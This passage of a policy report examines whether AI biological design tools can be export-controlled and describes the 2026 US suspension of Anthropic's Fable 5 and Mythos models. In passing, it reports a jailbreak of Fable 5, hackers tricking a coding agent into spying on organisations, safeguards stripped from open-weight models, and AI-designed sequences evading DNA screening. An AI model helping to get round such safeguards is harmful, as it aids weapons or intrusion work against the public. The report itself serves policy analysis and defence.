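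Even if the weights count as technology, to be controlled they must be information necessary for the "development", "production" or "use" of the virus. The group's definition of development includes design research and design data. A model that proposes changes to help Ebola enter human cells produces something very close to design data, at least while the altered virus still counts as Ebola. A model that only predicts which antibodies will stick to the surface protein also concerns the virus, but nobody needs it to make or alter the virus.

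The "required" test is also hard to apply to a virus because the lists set no performance level for one. A fermenter is listed by its volume, so officials can ask which drawings make that volume possible, but Ebola is listed by name. One official might say that the relevant function is entering human cells and that the model's weights are responsible for improving it. Another might answer that the virus already enters cells without a model. SIPRI has found that states also differ over "specially designed", the equivalent test for software, and that many are unsure how the rules apply to AI.

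The company probably needs a licence to send the weights if tests show that its private data made the model better at guiding changes to the virus, and probably doesn't if the model improved only at predicting antibodies. The original measurements are easier to classify, because a table of mutations and their effects is technical data in the ordinary sense, so the company should ask about a licence before sending those too. Emailing either one counts as an export, because the group's definition of "export" includes electronic transmission.

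### What publication removes from control

Two exclusions recur in all the main sets of rules. One is for material that is already public, and the other is for research.

| Exclusion | Australia Group | EU and UK dual-use lists | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public material | Software and technology "made available without restrictions upon its further dissemination" | The same definition | "Published" software and technology, which includes files on a website open to everyone |
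| Research | Technology from "basic scientific research", meaning work "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim" | The same definition | Software and technology from "fundamental research" that the researchers intend to publish, even if the work is applied |

An ordinary open-weight release easily meets the public-domain definition, since anyone may download the file and pass it on. Many developers attach a licence that forbids commercial use or requires credit. These terms rest on copyright, and the Australia Group provides that copyright restrictions don't take software or technology out of the public domain. A laboratory that gives its weights only to approved academics, who promise not to share them, has not put the model in the public domain, so the model would avoid control only if no list entry covered it.

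The exclusion makes sense for a journal article. A government gains nothing by requiring a license to export a paper that any library can lend, and scientists would lose a great deal. The same is true of model weights that thousands of people have already copied. But the rule also lets a developer end control over a model by publishing it, even though publication gives the most people access to it.

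It is less clear whether a developer needs a licence to publish controlled weights. The definition refers to material that "has been made available", and the weights are not yet public when the developer uploads them. The same problem arose with a scientific paper in 2012, when the Dutch government required the virologist Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before he published experiments on the spread of bird flu between ferrets. He got the licence but contested the need for it. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013, but an appeal court annulled that judgment on procedural grounds in 2015, leaving the question open. The American rules avoid much of the problem for researchers because they exempt the results of fundamental research before publication if the researchers intend to publish them.

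The research exclusions matter less for AI models. A model built to learn how proteins fold could count as basic science, but developing a vaccine or a detergent enzyme is a practical aim, so a European university doing either could not rely on the exclusion. An American university could, if it had accepted no restrictions on publishing. The Australia Group also applies its research exclusion only to technology, so if a model's weights are software, they have to qualify under the public-domain or retail exclusions instead.

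Publishing a model does not exempt everything that others later make from it. The vaccine company trained public weights on private data, which produced a new file that nobody outside the company has seen. An exporter therefore has to classify each version separately.

### Who has to follow the list

EBSA's *The Australia Group* (2020) notes that participants have no legal duty to follow the group's list. They do promise to apply the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), which cover intangible transfers as well as shipments. Under the guidelines, each decision to allow a transfer remains "the sole and sovereign judgment of the Government". Members may also control items that are not on the lists, so any of them could require export licences for biological design tools without asking the others.

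The guidelines aim to prevent one member from selling what another has refused. Before a member licenses an "essentially identical" export, it must consult the government that refused the licence. However, the guidelines define "essentially identical" as the same agent or chemical, or similar equipment going to the same customer, without mentioning software. If one government refused a licence for a synthesiser program, another could argue that it had no duty to consult.

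The Australia Group decides by consensus, including on new members. India was the most recent country to join, in 2018, and neither Russia nor China is a member. Non-members can unilaterally declare that they will follow the group's guidelines. Albania and Montenegro did so in 2025, the first since Kazakhstan in 2015, according to the Australia Group (2026). Under Resolution 1540, all UN members outside the group should also control the software in item 10, though many may not know that the entry exists.

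Writing a new entry into national law also takes time. The Bureau of Industry and Security used one rule to implement Australia Group decisions from meetings in 2023 and 2024. The rule, which added peptide synthesisers, took effect on 23 December 2024, well over a year after some of the decisions, the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg reported. The 2021 software entry took less time because the United States had drafted its own rule first. When the group later modified the synthesiser controls, the Public Health Agency of Canada told laboratories that the change would appear in the next edition of the national guide. Such a change also affects software, because the software entry depends on which machines the list covers.

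The Australia Group is still the most promising regime for a new biological entry. Brockmann (2025), in *The Australia Group at 40*, finds that it has the most consistent record of agreeing on changes to its lists, and it has a permanent body of technical experts on new technologies. He cites the usual explanations for delay: the regimes meet at most twice a year, need consensus and lack high-level political support. He adds that governments struggle to write a technical description while the technology is still changing quickly, which applies especially to AI.

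### AI on the agenda in 2025 and 2026

Australia Group members have discussed AI at their last two annual meetings. At the July 2025 meeting in Sydney, they "noted both its benefits and risks" (Australia Group, 2025). The chair's statement from the June 2026 meeting in Paris repeats that sentence almost word for word. Both statements report changes to the control lists, but neither announces a control on AI models. *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response*, an article in The Strategist, urged the Australian government to make these discussions a priority.

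Changes elsewhere, including the Wassenaar Arrangement's 2025 revisions, have concerned other technologies. The EU has added AI processors to its dual-use list, according to MLex's *EU’s dual-use goods export-control list updated to include new technologies*, but controlling the chips that run models does not put any model on the list. SIPRI suggests new Wassenaar or EU entries for particular sensitive AI technologies, such as facial recognition. It also asks governments to publish guidance on when a model counts as "required" technology or "specially designed" software. For the vaccine company, such guidance might be more useful than a new entry, and a government could issue it without anyone else's consent.

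## Can a biological design tool be defined well enough to be controlled?

An entry on a control list has to describe an item precisely enough for a seller to know whether a product needs a licence. For example, a seller can easily check whether a fermenter holds 20 litres. Biological design tools are harder to describe, because a model used by a detergent chemist may share its architecture, size and most of its training data with one that could help someone alter a virus. A broad entry would require licences for hundreds of harmless academic projects, while a narrow one could miss the few models that worry biosecurity specialists.

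Drafters could define the controlled models by training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), training data, measured capability or intended function. A definition looks feasible for specialised models built around a listed pathogen. For general models of proteins and genomes, no test yet separates the dangerous ones from the useful ones.

### How many tools there are, and how many are open

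RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, have tried to rank biological tools by risk, using a method described in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026). They collected 1,131 tools from 76 countries, mostly by searching the scientific literature, and judged that 367 might have frontier capabilities. From these they picked 57 covering a range of tasks and designs, and assessed how far each could help with misuse, how mature it was and how easily people could get it.

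RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning that they should get case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Some of the Red tools can predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen to evade immunity. Zakaria reports that more than 60 per cent of the Red tools are open source. The researchers chose the 57 from the most advanced tools and did not score the other thousand or so, so these figures do not mean that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous.

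A second survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, is larger but less detailed. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI development, searched for papers on models released since September 2024 and found about 34,000 candidates. Its researchers used language models to filter the papers and extract the details, and reviewed 72 notable models by hand. The final database has 1,196 models, of which only 3.2 per cent have any documented safeguard, such as filtered training data or limits on who may use the model. More than half of the models with safeguards are large general chatbots. Among the other models in the database, 1.4 per cent have a documented safeguard, which is fewer than 20 models.

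An earlier Epoch AI dataset of more than 360 models gave a similar result. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov found safeguards in fewer than 3 per cent of them in 2025. Both counts depend on what developers write down and largely miss models that drug companies keep in-house.

In the larger survey, about 23 per cent of the models have open weights, 58 per cent come with public code for running them, and 3.8 per cent are available solely through an API. Keeping the weights private also protects a small biological model less than a large chatbot, because another laboratory with a modest budget can train its own version if the training data and training code are both public. Developers share the training data for 46 per cent of the models and the training code for 28 per cent.

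### The difficulties that researchers named in 2023

In 2023, when governments were writing their first rules for large AI models, Moulange and colleagues identified four obstacles to regulating biological design tools. All four remain, though the evidence on some of them has changed.

- Regulators could not tell harmful tools from permissible ones. Moulange and colleagues asked for precise definitions of a "biological design tool of concern". The risk index now gives governments a way to decide which tools to examine first, but a rating by experts is not a definition that an exporter can apply.
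- Limits on computing power would miss most design tools because the tools are small. This is still true of most of them, although the largest genome models now use far more computing than the examples from 2023.
- Developers were scattered and mostly non-commercial. The 57 tools in the index come from 24 countries, and Epoch AI finds that universities produce the vast majority of publicly documented models. But companies are much more prominent among the 72 notable models, so a regulator interested only in the leading models would have fewer academic groups to trace.
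- Open publication let users remove safeguards. That still holds for every open-weight model, and the public-domain exclusion takes such models out of export control in any case.

Moulange and colleagues also suggested US policy on risky biological research as a model for the missing definition. The policy lists "experiments of concern" by their result, such as changing which species a pathogen can infect, and does not mention the technology used. It was contested and under revision at the time.

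### Training compute

The United States has tried a definition based on the amount of computation used in training. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report a model to the government if its training used more than a set number of operations (single additions or multiplications). The threshold was 10^26 operations for models in general and 10^23 for those "using primarily biological sequence data" (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, *Mind the Gap*, 2024). The order did not require an export licence, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

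Evo 2, a genome model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, would have passed the biological threshold easily. It has up to 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, according to *Foundation models in plant molecular biology*. A common rule of thumb allows six operations for each parameter and each letter of training data:

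6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10^24 operations

That is about 22 times the threshold. The figure is approximate because the rule comes from language models with a different architecture, but it would have to be about 22 times too high for the true value to fall below the threshold. Moulange and colleagues estimate that RoseTTAFold, the protein-structure model from 2021, used at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations, about 1/270 of the threshold.

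A compute threshold has advantages for a regulator because developers can work out the number from their own records, often before training begins, and nobody has to publish a description of a dangerous capability. But the threshold is useful only if models above it are generally riskier than models below it. More compute strongly predicts more capability in chatbots, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* describes it as an open question whether the same is true of biological tools. Epoch AI suggests that the amount and quality of data limit progress in biology more than compute does, perhaps even more so for capabilities related to misuse. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that a relatively light model can design new viruses that infect bacteria if its developers fine-tune it on good data.

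Khlaaf and her co-authors reject compute thresholds altogether, arguing that developers have built equally capable copies of large models with much less computing power. Their examples are mainly general-purpose models, so for biology GovAI's uncertainty is the safer position.

The 10^23 threshold would also have covered some legitimate research and left out some dangerous models. It would have applied to Evo 2, which plant scientists use to predict the effects of mutations when breeding disease-resistant crops. A model that generates toxic chemicals would have faced only the general threshold, which is a thousand times higher, because it learns from chemical structures rather than biological sequences.

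Fine-tuning also makes a compute threshold hard to apply. About one in five models in Epoch AI's survey started from an existing model, and 58 of them started from the ESM-2 family of protein models. If a rule counts the compute used to train the original model, every small crop-science project built on Evo 2 is above the threshold. If it doesn't, a developer can stay below the threshold by adding a little training to a large public model.

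### Training data

A definition could instead cover models trained on data about dangerous organisms. Khlaaf and her co-authors argue that export controls should focus on training data, because AI systems are distinguished by what they learn, while much of their hardware and software is ordinary. They were concerned with personal data in military targeting, but the argument suits biology well because the Australia Group already lists pathogens and developers normally know which datasets they used.

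Evo 2's developers drew such a line themselves. For safety reasons, they excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data, and they then found that the model performed poorly on proteins from viruses that infect humans, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that later tests of open-weight models found that harmful knowledge may survive this kind of filtering and that users can recover it with common techniques.

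A data rule would therefore have to apply to each new version of a model, because later users may have added data that the original was not trained on.

The drafters would also have to decide how much training data about a listed pathogen brings a model under the rule. If a single sequence is enough, the rule covers almost every general protein model. It might even cover Evo 2, although its developers excluded viruses, because the Australia Group also lists bacteria. If such data must make up most of the training set, the rule misses the vaccine company's Ebola model, because fine-tuning added only a little data to a general model. A better rule would cover any model trained, at any stage, on data collected specifically about a listed pathogen.

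Even that rule would cover much ordinary public-health work. Epoch AI counts 38 models trained on GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences that researchers use mainly for models of pathogens. Such research would include some of the influenza viruses on the Australia Group's list, and the people who study outbreaks and design vaccines would be the most likely to need a licence.

A developer's statement about training data is also hard to check, because the model's weights do not contain a readable list of the data. Researchers can sometimes probe a model to find out whether it was trained on a particular item, but a licensing officer would usually have to rely on the developer's records.

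### Measured capability

Controlling models by what they can do seems sensible, since that is what worries governments. An agreed capability threshold could also supply the performance level that the current lists lack for viruses.

The UK's AI Security Institute is one of several candidates to run the test. It is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates advanced AI models, according to *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026). In October 2026 the British government also announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money. The government text in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* describes the lab's first tasks as detecting biological threats and speeding up vaccines and treatments, and does not mention testing design tools for export licences.

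Private organisations do some of this work too. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tests OpenAI's models with questions that range from general biology to practical troubleshooting, and RAND has built a benchmark that tests whether language models can choose the right biological tool for a task. Both mainly test general AI models, and developers of specialised tools rarely test their own. Only 2.3 per cent of the models in Epoch AI's survey come with a reported risk evaluation, and about two-thirds of those are large chatbots.

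Suppose the vaccine company applies for a licence to send its private weights abroad and attaches test results in which the model predicts the effects of mutations 30 per cent more accurately than the public model it started from. The licensing officer would need to know whether the improvement matters, and that depends on what someone could do with the better predictions in a laboratory. Finding out directly would mean making the altered viruses, which nobody should do to settle a licence application. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says that testing the risk from end to end is very hard and that researchers rely on "snapshots" of particular steps.

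The officer would also have to decide which version of the model to test. Guerra's team found it cheap and easy to remove the safeguards from several open-weight models. If the company plans to hand over the weights, a test with the safeguards switched on is a poor measure of what the recipient could do with them. A model that passes when tested on its own may also become more useful when an AI agent operates it together with other tools.

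Secrecy is a further obstacle, which the other three definitions largely avoid. A company cannot classify its own model unless it can see the test and the threshold score. But a public test of dangerous capabilities would tell attackers what to look for, and would let a dishonest developer tune a model to score below the threshold. Assessors have so far favoured secrecy. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the risk index does not name the 57 tools it rated. RAND plans a public website for the index's successor, a continuously updated observatory, but will share the detailed assessments only with trusted governments. It will also give developers a calculator for rating their own models, though this will not serve as a safety certificate.

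A government could work around this by testing models itself and telling individual developers that they need a licence. That would be practical for a few dozen models but hard to extend to more than a thousand. Each Australia Group member would also have to accept the others' results or repeat the tests.

### Intended function

Control lists often define an item by what its maker designed it to do, as entry 2D352 does for synthesiser software. An exporter can usually apply such a definition without a laboratory or a secret test.

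The industry has begun to sort biological tools in the same way. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of leading AI companies, focuses on tools that materially contribute to designing, engineering or optimising something biological, or to planning experiments. It gives less attention to tools for harmless classification, interpretation and quality control. This is a reasonable way to set research priorities, but it would be far too broad as a legal definition. Protein engineering and small-molecule design alone make up nearly half of Epoch AI's database, and most of that work concerns medicines, enzymes and basic science.

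An entry based on a narrower function, such as predicting how a pathogen's mutations affect immunity, would cover some of the tools that the risk index rated Red. It would also cover tools that vaccine designers need to work out which mutations a vaccine must withstand. Developers could avoid the entry by describing the same model as a general predictor of mutations, so officials would have to check what the developers trained and tested it to do, as well as how they describe it.

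Function also becomes less clear when people combine tools. A program that only scores molecules can guide another that proposes them, and the two together can design molecules. Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues got predicted poisons from a drug-discovery model just by redirecting it. Zakaria observes that the boundaries between design tools, general biology models and general AI are already blurring. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center attribute the risk to the combination of advanced AI models, biological data and manufacturing. A control-list entry that describes one program cannot cover a combination that a user assembles later.

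The four approaches give different answers for the models discussed so far:

| Test | Detergent chemist's open model | Vaccine company's private model | Evo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^23 training operations | Probably not | Only if the original model used that many and they count | Yes |
| Trained on data about a listed pathogen | Yes, if any amount counts | Yes | Possibly for bacteria, but not for the excluded viruses |
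| Measured ability to guide changes to a listed pathogen | Unknown without testing | Yes, if tests show it | Poor on proteins from human viruses, as released |
| Built to design biological sequences | Yes | Arguably, since it ranks variants | Yes |
| Built for work on a listed pathogen | No | Yes | No |

The most workable entry would define models by both their training data and their function. It could cover models trained on unpublished experimental data about a listed pathogen to predict or design changes to that pathogen. The vaccine company would then clearly need a licence, and the detergent chemist would not. But the entry would leave out general models that a user could download and adapt. The adapted version might meet the definition, but someone who made it for an attack would not apply for a licence.

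### How strong is the case for control?

Even a well-drafted entry would burden legitimate science, so it matters how much design tools add to the danger. The clearest evidence that these tools can produce working organisms comes from research on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. In work first made public in 2025, scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo models to design complete phage genomes. When they built the designs in a laboratory, 16 of them became phages that infected and killed *E. coli*, Hindustan Times reports.

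The experiment shows that such models can produce more than theoretical designs. It is weaker evidence about human diseases, because phages do not infect people, the scientists were experts with a suitable laboratory, and Evo 2 did poorly on proteins from human viruses. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the laboratory work that follows a digital design also offers several chances to reduce the risk. One safeguard at that stage is the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers found that AI-generated sequences could get past this software, which led to updated detection methods.

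The same ability may help patients. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* mentions a Californian laboratory's recent claim that it had used AI to create a virus to attack antibiotic-resistant bacteria and had given the virus to a patient. A definition that covered every model able to design a virus would cover this work too.

Research on novices has mostly concerned chatbots. In February 2026 Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted biology tasks in a real laboratory. Those with access to mid-2025 chatbots did not do significantly better on the main measure than those without. This is the best direct evidence available on beginners doing laboratory work, and it counts against the claim that a chatbot of that period could turn a beginner into a capable virologist. However, the trial may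 have been too small to detect a modest benefit, and newer models may help more. The trial also did not test design tools, so it gives little guidance on whether to license them.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) read the evidence on chatbots more pessimistically, arguing in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that general models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds no strong evidence in developers' tests that chatbots enable amateurs to develop such weapons, but adds that the tests provide only limited information. Its researchers still thought Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was largely justified in tightening its safeguards, because the danger was plausible. Epoch AI's position is easier to defend, because getting a beginner through months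 of laboratory work is much harder than giving good advice in a test.

AI developers became more worried about biological risks in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are expanding their biological risk tests and vetting users who want advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told the newspaper that he expected AI to cause a major alarm in biology within a year, and possibly a real incident. SecureBio assessed OpenAI models and concluded that their potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern, but it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get round the safeguards.

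Design tools mainly raise the concern about experts, because they are of little use to someone who cannot judge or build what they propose. In 2023 Moulange and colleagues expected misuse to come first from well-resourced and technically competent groups, such as state weapons programmes. These are also the groups that a licence is least likely to stop. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, RAND researchers who studied each stage of a biological attack concluded that limits on access might stop individuals with few resources, but that states and other sophisticated groups might be unaffected.

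An export licence for design tools would therefore most hinder people between these extremes, such as a small group with one trained biologist and no government behind it. This category could grow if AI agents learn to run the tools well for untrained users. The current evidence supports controlling a small number of specialised private models, but not requiring a licence for every model that can design a protein.

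## How have governments controlled AI models directly?

A government can restrict an AI model without describing it on a control list. Under a catch-all control, an unlisted item needs a licence if the exporter knows that a customer wants it for a weapon, or if officials warn the exporter of that risk. The United States has also targeted AI models more directly. In January 2025 it added the weights of the largest closed models to its control list, but it never enforced the entry and deleted it in November 2026. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off its two most capable models worldwide for more than two weeks. The reported reason for the letter was hacking, not biology, and the list entry was too narrow to cover even the largest biological design tools.

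### Controls that need no list entry

The main American rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security administers. Section 744.4 requires a licence for any item subject to the regulations if the exporter knows that it will help somebody design, develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical or biological weapons. The requirement applies to every destination, including allied countries.

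Exporters cannot escape the rule by not asking questions. Under the regulations, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded or wilfully avoided the facts. Suppose an American company sells private copies of a protein-design model, and a customer asks how to make a toxin survive heat. A sales manager who deletes the email and sends the weights has knowledge in this sense, but knowing only that the customer runs a foreign laboratory would not be enough.

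The government can also trigger the requirement, whatever the company itself believes, by sending an "is informed" letter telling it that it needs a licence for specified exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the government uses such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to Chinese customers who may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction. The government does not publish the letters, but they often precede public rules.

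Section 744.6 controls what people do as well as what they export. American citizens, permanent residents and companies, and anyone in the United States, need a licence to support chemical or biological weapons work anywhere in the world. Support includes any contract, service or employment that the person knows may assist such work, whether or not the regulations cover the item involved. An American consultant in Singapore who fine-tuned a free, open-weight model for a foreign chemical or biological weapons programme without a licence would break this rule, even though the model was exempt from control.

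Article 4 of the EU's dual-use regulation has a similar catch-all. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if a national authority informs them that it is or may be intended for use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. An exporter who is aware of such an intention must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. Member states may extend the duty to exporters who have grounds for suspicion. The regulation covers software and technology, and counts making them available electronically to people outside the EU as an export.

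| | EAR 744.4 | EAR 744.6 | EU Article 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it controls | Exports of items subject to the US regulations | Support by US persons, with any item or none | Exports of unlisted dual-use items |
| What the person must know | Somebody will use the item for chemical or biological weapons | The support may assist such weapons | The item is intended for such weapons |
| What the person must then do | Get a licence | Get a licence | Notify the authority, which decides |
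| Can officials trigger it by notice? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These rules are hard to apply to a public release because they depend on what a particular person will do with the item. When developers put a model's weights online, they have no customer to assess. They may suspect that one of several thousand downloaders has bad intentions, but they do not know that any of them will use the model for a weapon. In the United States, section 744.4 also stops applying once the weights are public, because the regulations do not cover published software or technology. Officials could send a letter before the release, but they would have to explain which weapons use they feared without being able to name a user.

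Catch-all controls work much better in the case of the vaccine company that wants to send its private Ebola model to one partner abroad. If the government had intelligence that the partner worked for a weapons programme, it could stop the transfer by letter, without anyone having to settle whether the control list covered the model's weights.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The most direct attempt to put AI models on an export control list was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which the Biden administration issued in its last week. Most of the rule concerned the advanced chips used to train models. It also created entry 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and required a licence to export them to any country. Exceptions allowed transfers to companies based in 18 partner economies,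 such as Japan and Germany, under certain conditions.

The Bureau chose to control weights because model architectures and supporting code are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, while training new weights is expensive. It aimed to keep the most advanced weights in the United States or in secure facilities abroad. The rule placed no new restrictions on foreign customers' use of the models through apps and APIs.

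Open-weight models needed no licence, in line with the Bureau's general practice. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) says this is because a model cannot in practice be contained once it is published.

The Bureau gave biological weapons as one reason for the rule, warning that a model trained on chemical compounds or biological sequences could give non-experts protocols and troubleshooting advice for making weapons. That description fits a chatbot better than a design tool. The threshold was also far too high to cover design tools. Training Evo 2 took about 1/45 of the limit, and training RoseTTAFold took at most about 1/270,000. President Biden's 2023 order on AI had set a separate, lower reporting threshold for biological models, but entry 4E091 had no equivalent.

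Companies were supposed to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, but it did not amend the regulations. According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), the rule was still formally in force in mid-2026, although the Bureau was not enforcing it. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a new rule on chips removed entry 4E091 with effect from 19 November 2026. The American control list therefore no longer has an entry for AI model weights, and any duty that Resolution 1540 attached to that entry has ended.

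### Eighteen days in June

The next control came in a private letter. Anthropic had warned about the hacking abilities of its Mythos model and held it back from wide release. On 9 June 2026 it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against misuse for hacking. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards), and Reddie reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the administration.

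Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. A Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026) adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

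Officials and Anthropic's technical staff negotiated for the next two weeks. On 26 June a letter from Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day.

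The withdrawal had conditions. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by lawyers who represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit against the government, lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also trained a new filter that it says blocks the jailbreak in more than 99 per cent of cases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

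### The two legal grounds

The American law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets the Bureau require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick told Anthropic that officials feared this outcome, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn.

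An export-control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used its emerging-technology power before. That can be true only of using the power by letter, because the Bureau relied on the same part of the 2018 law when it added synthesiser software to the export control list in 2021, after publishing a draft and taking comments.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked about this difference in a letter, the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether, before identifying the models as an emerging technology, the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process they believed the law required. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not need one,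 S&P Global (2026) reports.

Kessler's answer is stronger for the military-intelligence ground than for the emerging-technology ground. The 2018 law mentions informing a person as one way to impose an interim control, but the controls apply to technologies the government has already identified through the process the members asked about. The military-intelligence rule doesn't depend on that process, but it targets particular users and countries. Lutnick's letter applied to every foreign person, including a nurse in Canada or an Anthropic engineer from France. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

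### Is a model "technology"?

Anthropic's models must also be something the law can control. The 2018 law defines technology to include information "necessary" for developing, producing or using an item, while the EAR use the word "required". Mayer Brown objects that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item for which Fable or Mythos was necessary. The firm adds that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

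The government could reply that a model is software. In the Diffusion Rule, the Bureau described AI models as software programs made up of mathematical operations, and in 2021 it had argued that "technology" in the emerging-technology provisions was broad enough to include software. The military-intelligence rule applies to any item subject to the EAR, so it does not require a model to be technology. This reasonably answers the narrow point about definitions, but it is hard to reconcile with entry 4E091. The E marks that entry as technology, so the Bureau had apparently put the weights in one category and the program in another.

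Classification matters more for a biological design tool than it did in Anthropic's case, because Anthropic had not sent its customers any file. If the vaccine company emails its weights abroad, the file must count as either software or technology, and a letter citing a biological weapons risk could cover both.

### Is remote access an export?

The weights of Fable 5 stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled, while customers sent questions and received answers. Three advisory opinions that the Bureau issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014 had led many companies to assume that this was not an export. Under this position, as Mayer Brown summarises it, remote use of cloud software is outside the regulations if no technology or source code reaches the user. The reason, according to earlier guidance quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), is that a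 provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

Lutnick's letter also applied to deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The case for applying this rule is fairly strong for a foreign engineer at Anthropic who can open the weights or read the code, but much weaker for a foreign student who asks the model to correct an essay and sees neither. Reddie observes that the government treats access to a capability as comparable to receiving controlled technical knowledge, and that it is debatable whether existing law supports this.

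A narrower argument for control is that a model's answer may transfer controlled technology even though the weights have not moved, as with the model trained on centrifuge manuals. A licence requirement for such answers would be easier to defend, though nothing in the published descriptions of the advisory opinions suggests that the Bureau had them in mind. The requirement would depend on what the model produced, so it would not justify banning every use by every foreigner, most of whom never ask for anything sensitive.

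The same argument applies to a biological design tool offered through an API. A foreign user who asks for changes that would make a listed virus more infectious might receive controlled technology, while one who asks for an improved detergent enzyme would not. The operator can see the request before sending an answer.

### The case for the letter and the case against it

The government had good reason to worry about remote access. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that state-backed hackers had tricked its coding agent into trying to spy on about thirty organisations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that Anthropic attributed the attacks to China with high confidence and estimated that its agent had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. Only a few intrusions succeeded. The attackers did not need to steal the model's weights, so a control on weights alone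 would not have stopped them.

A letter also takes effect immediately, which helps if a dangerous jailbreak is already circulating. Kessler told the committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call from Amazon. He said another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made such technical assessments. Axios reports that the administration thinks Anthropic failed to take Amazon's concerns seriously. The new filter is some evidence that the pressure worked.

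Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could reproduce the results. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, and the government never published its own evaluation, so outsiders cannot check whether Fable posed an unusual risk.

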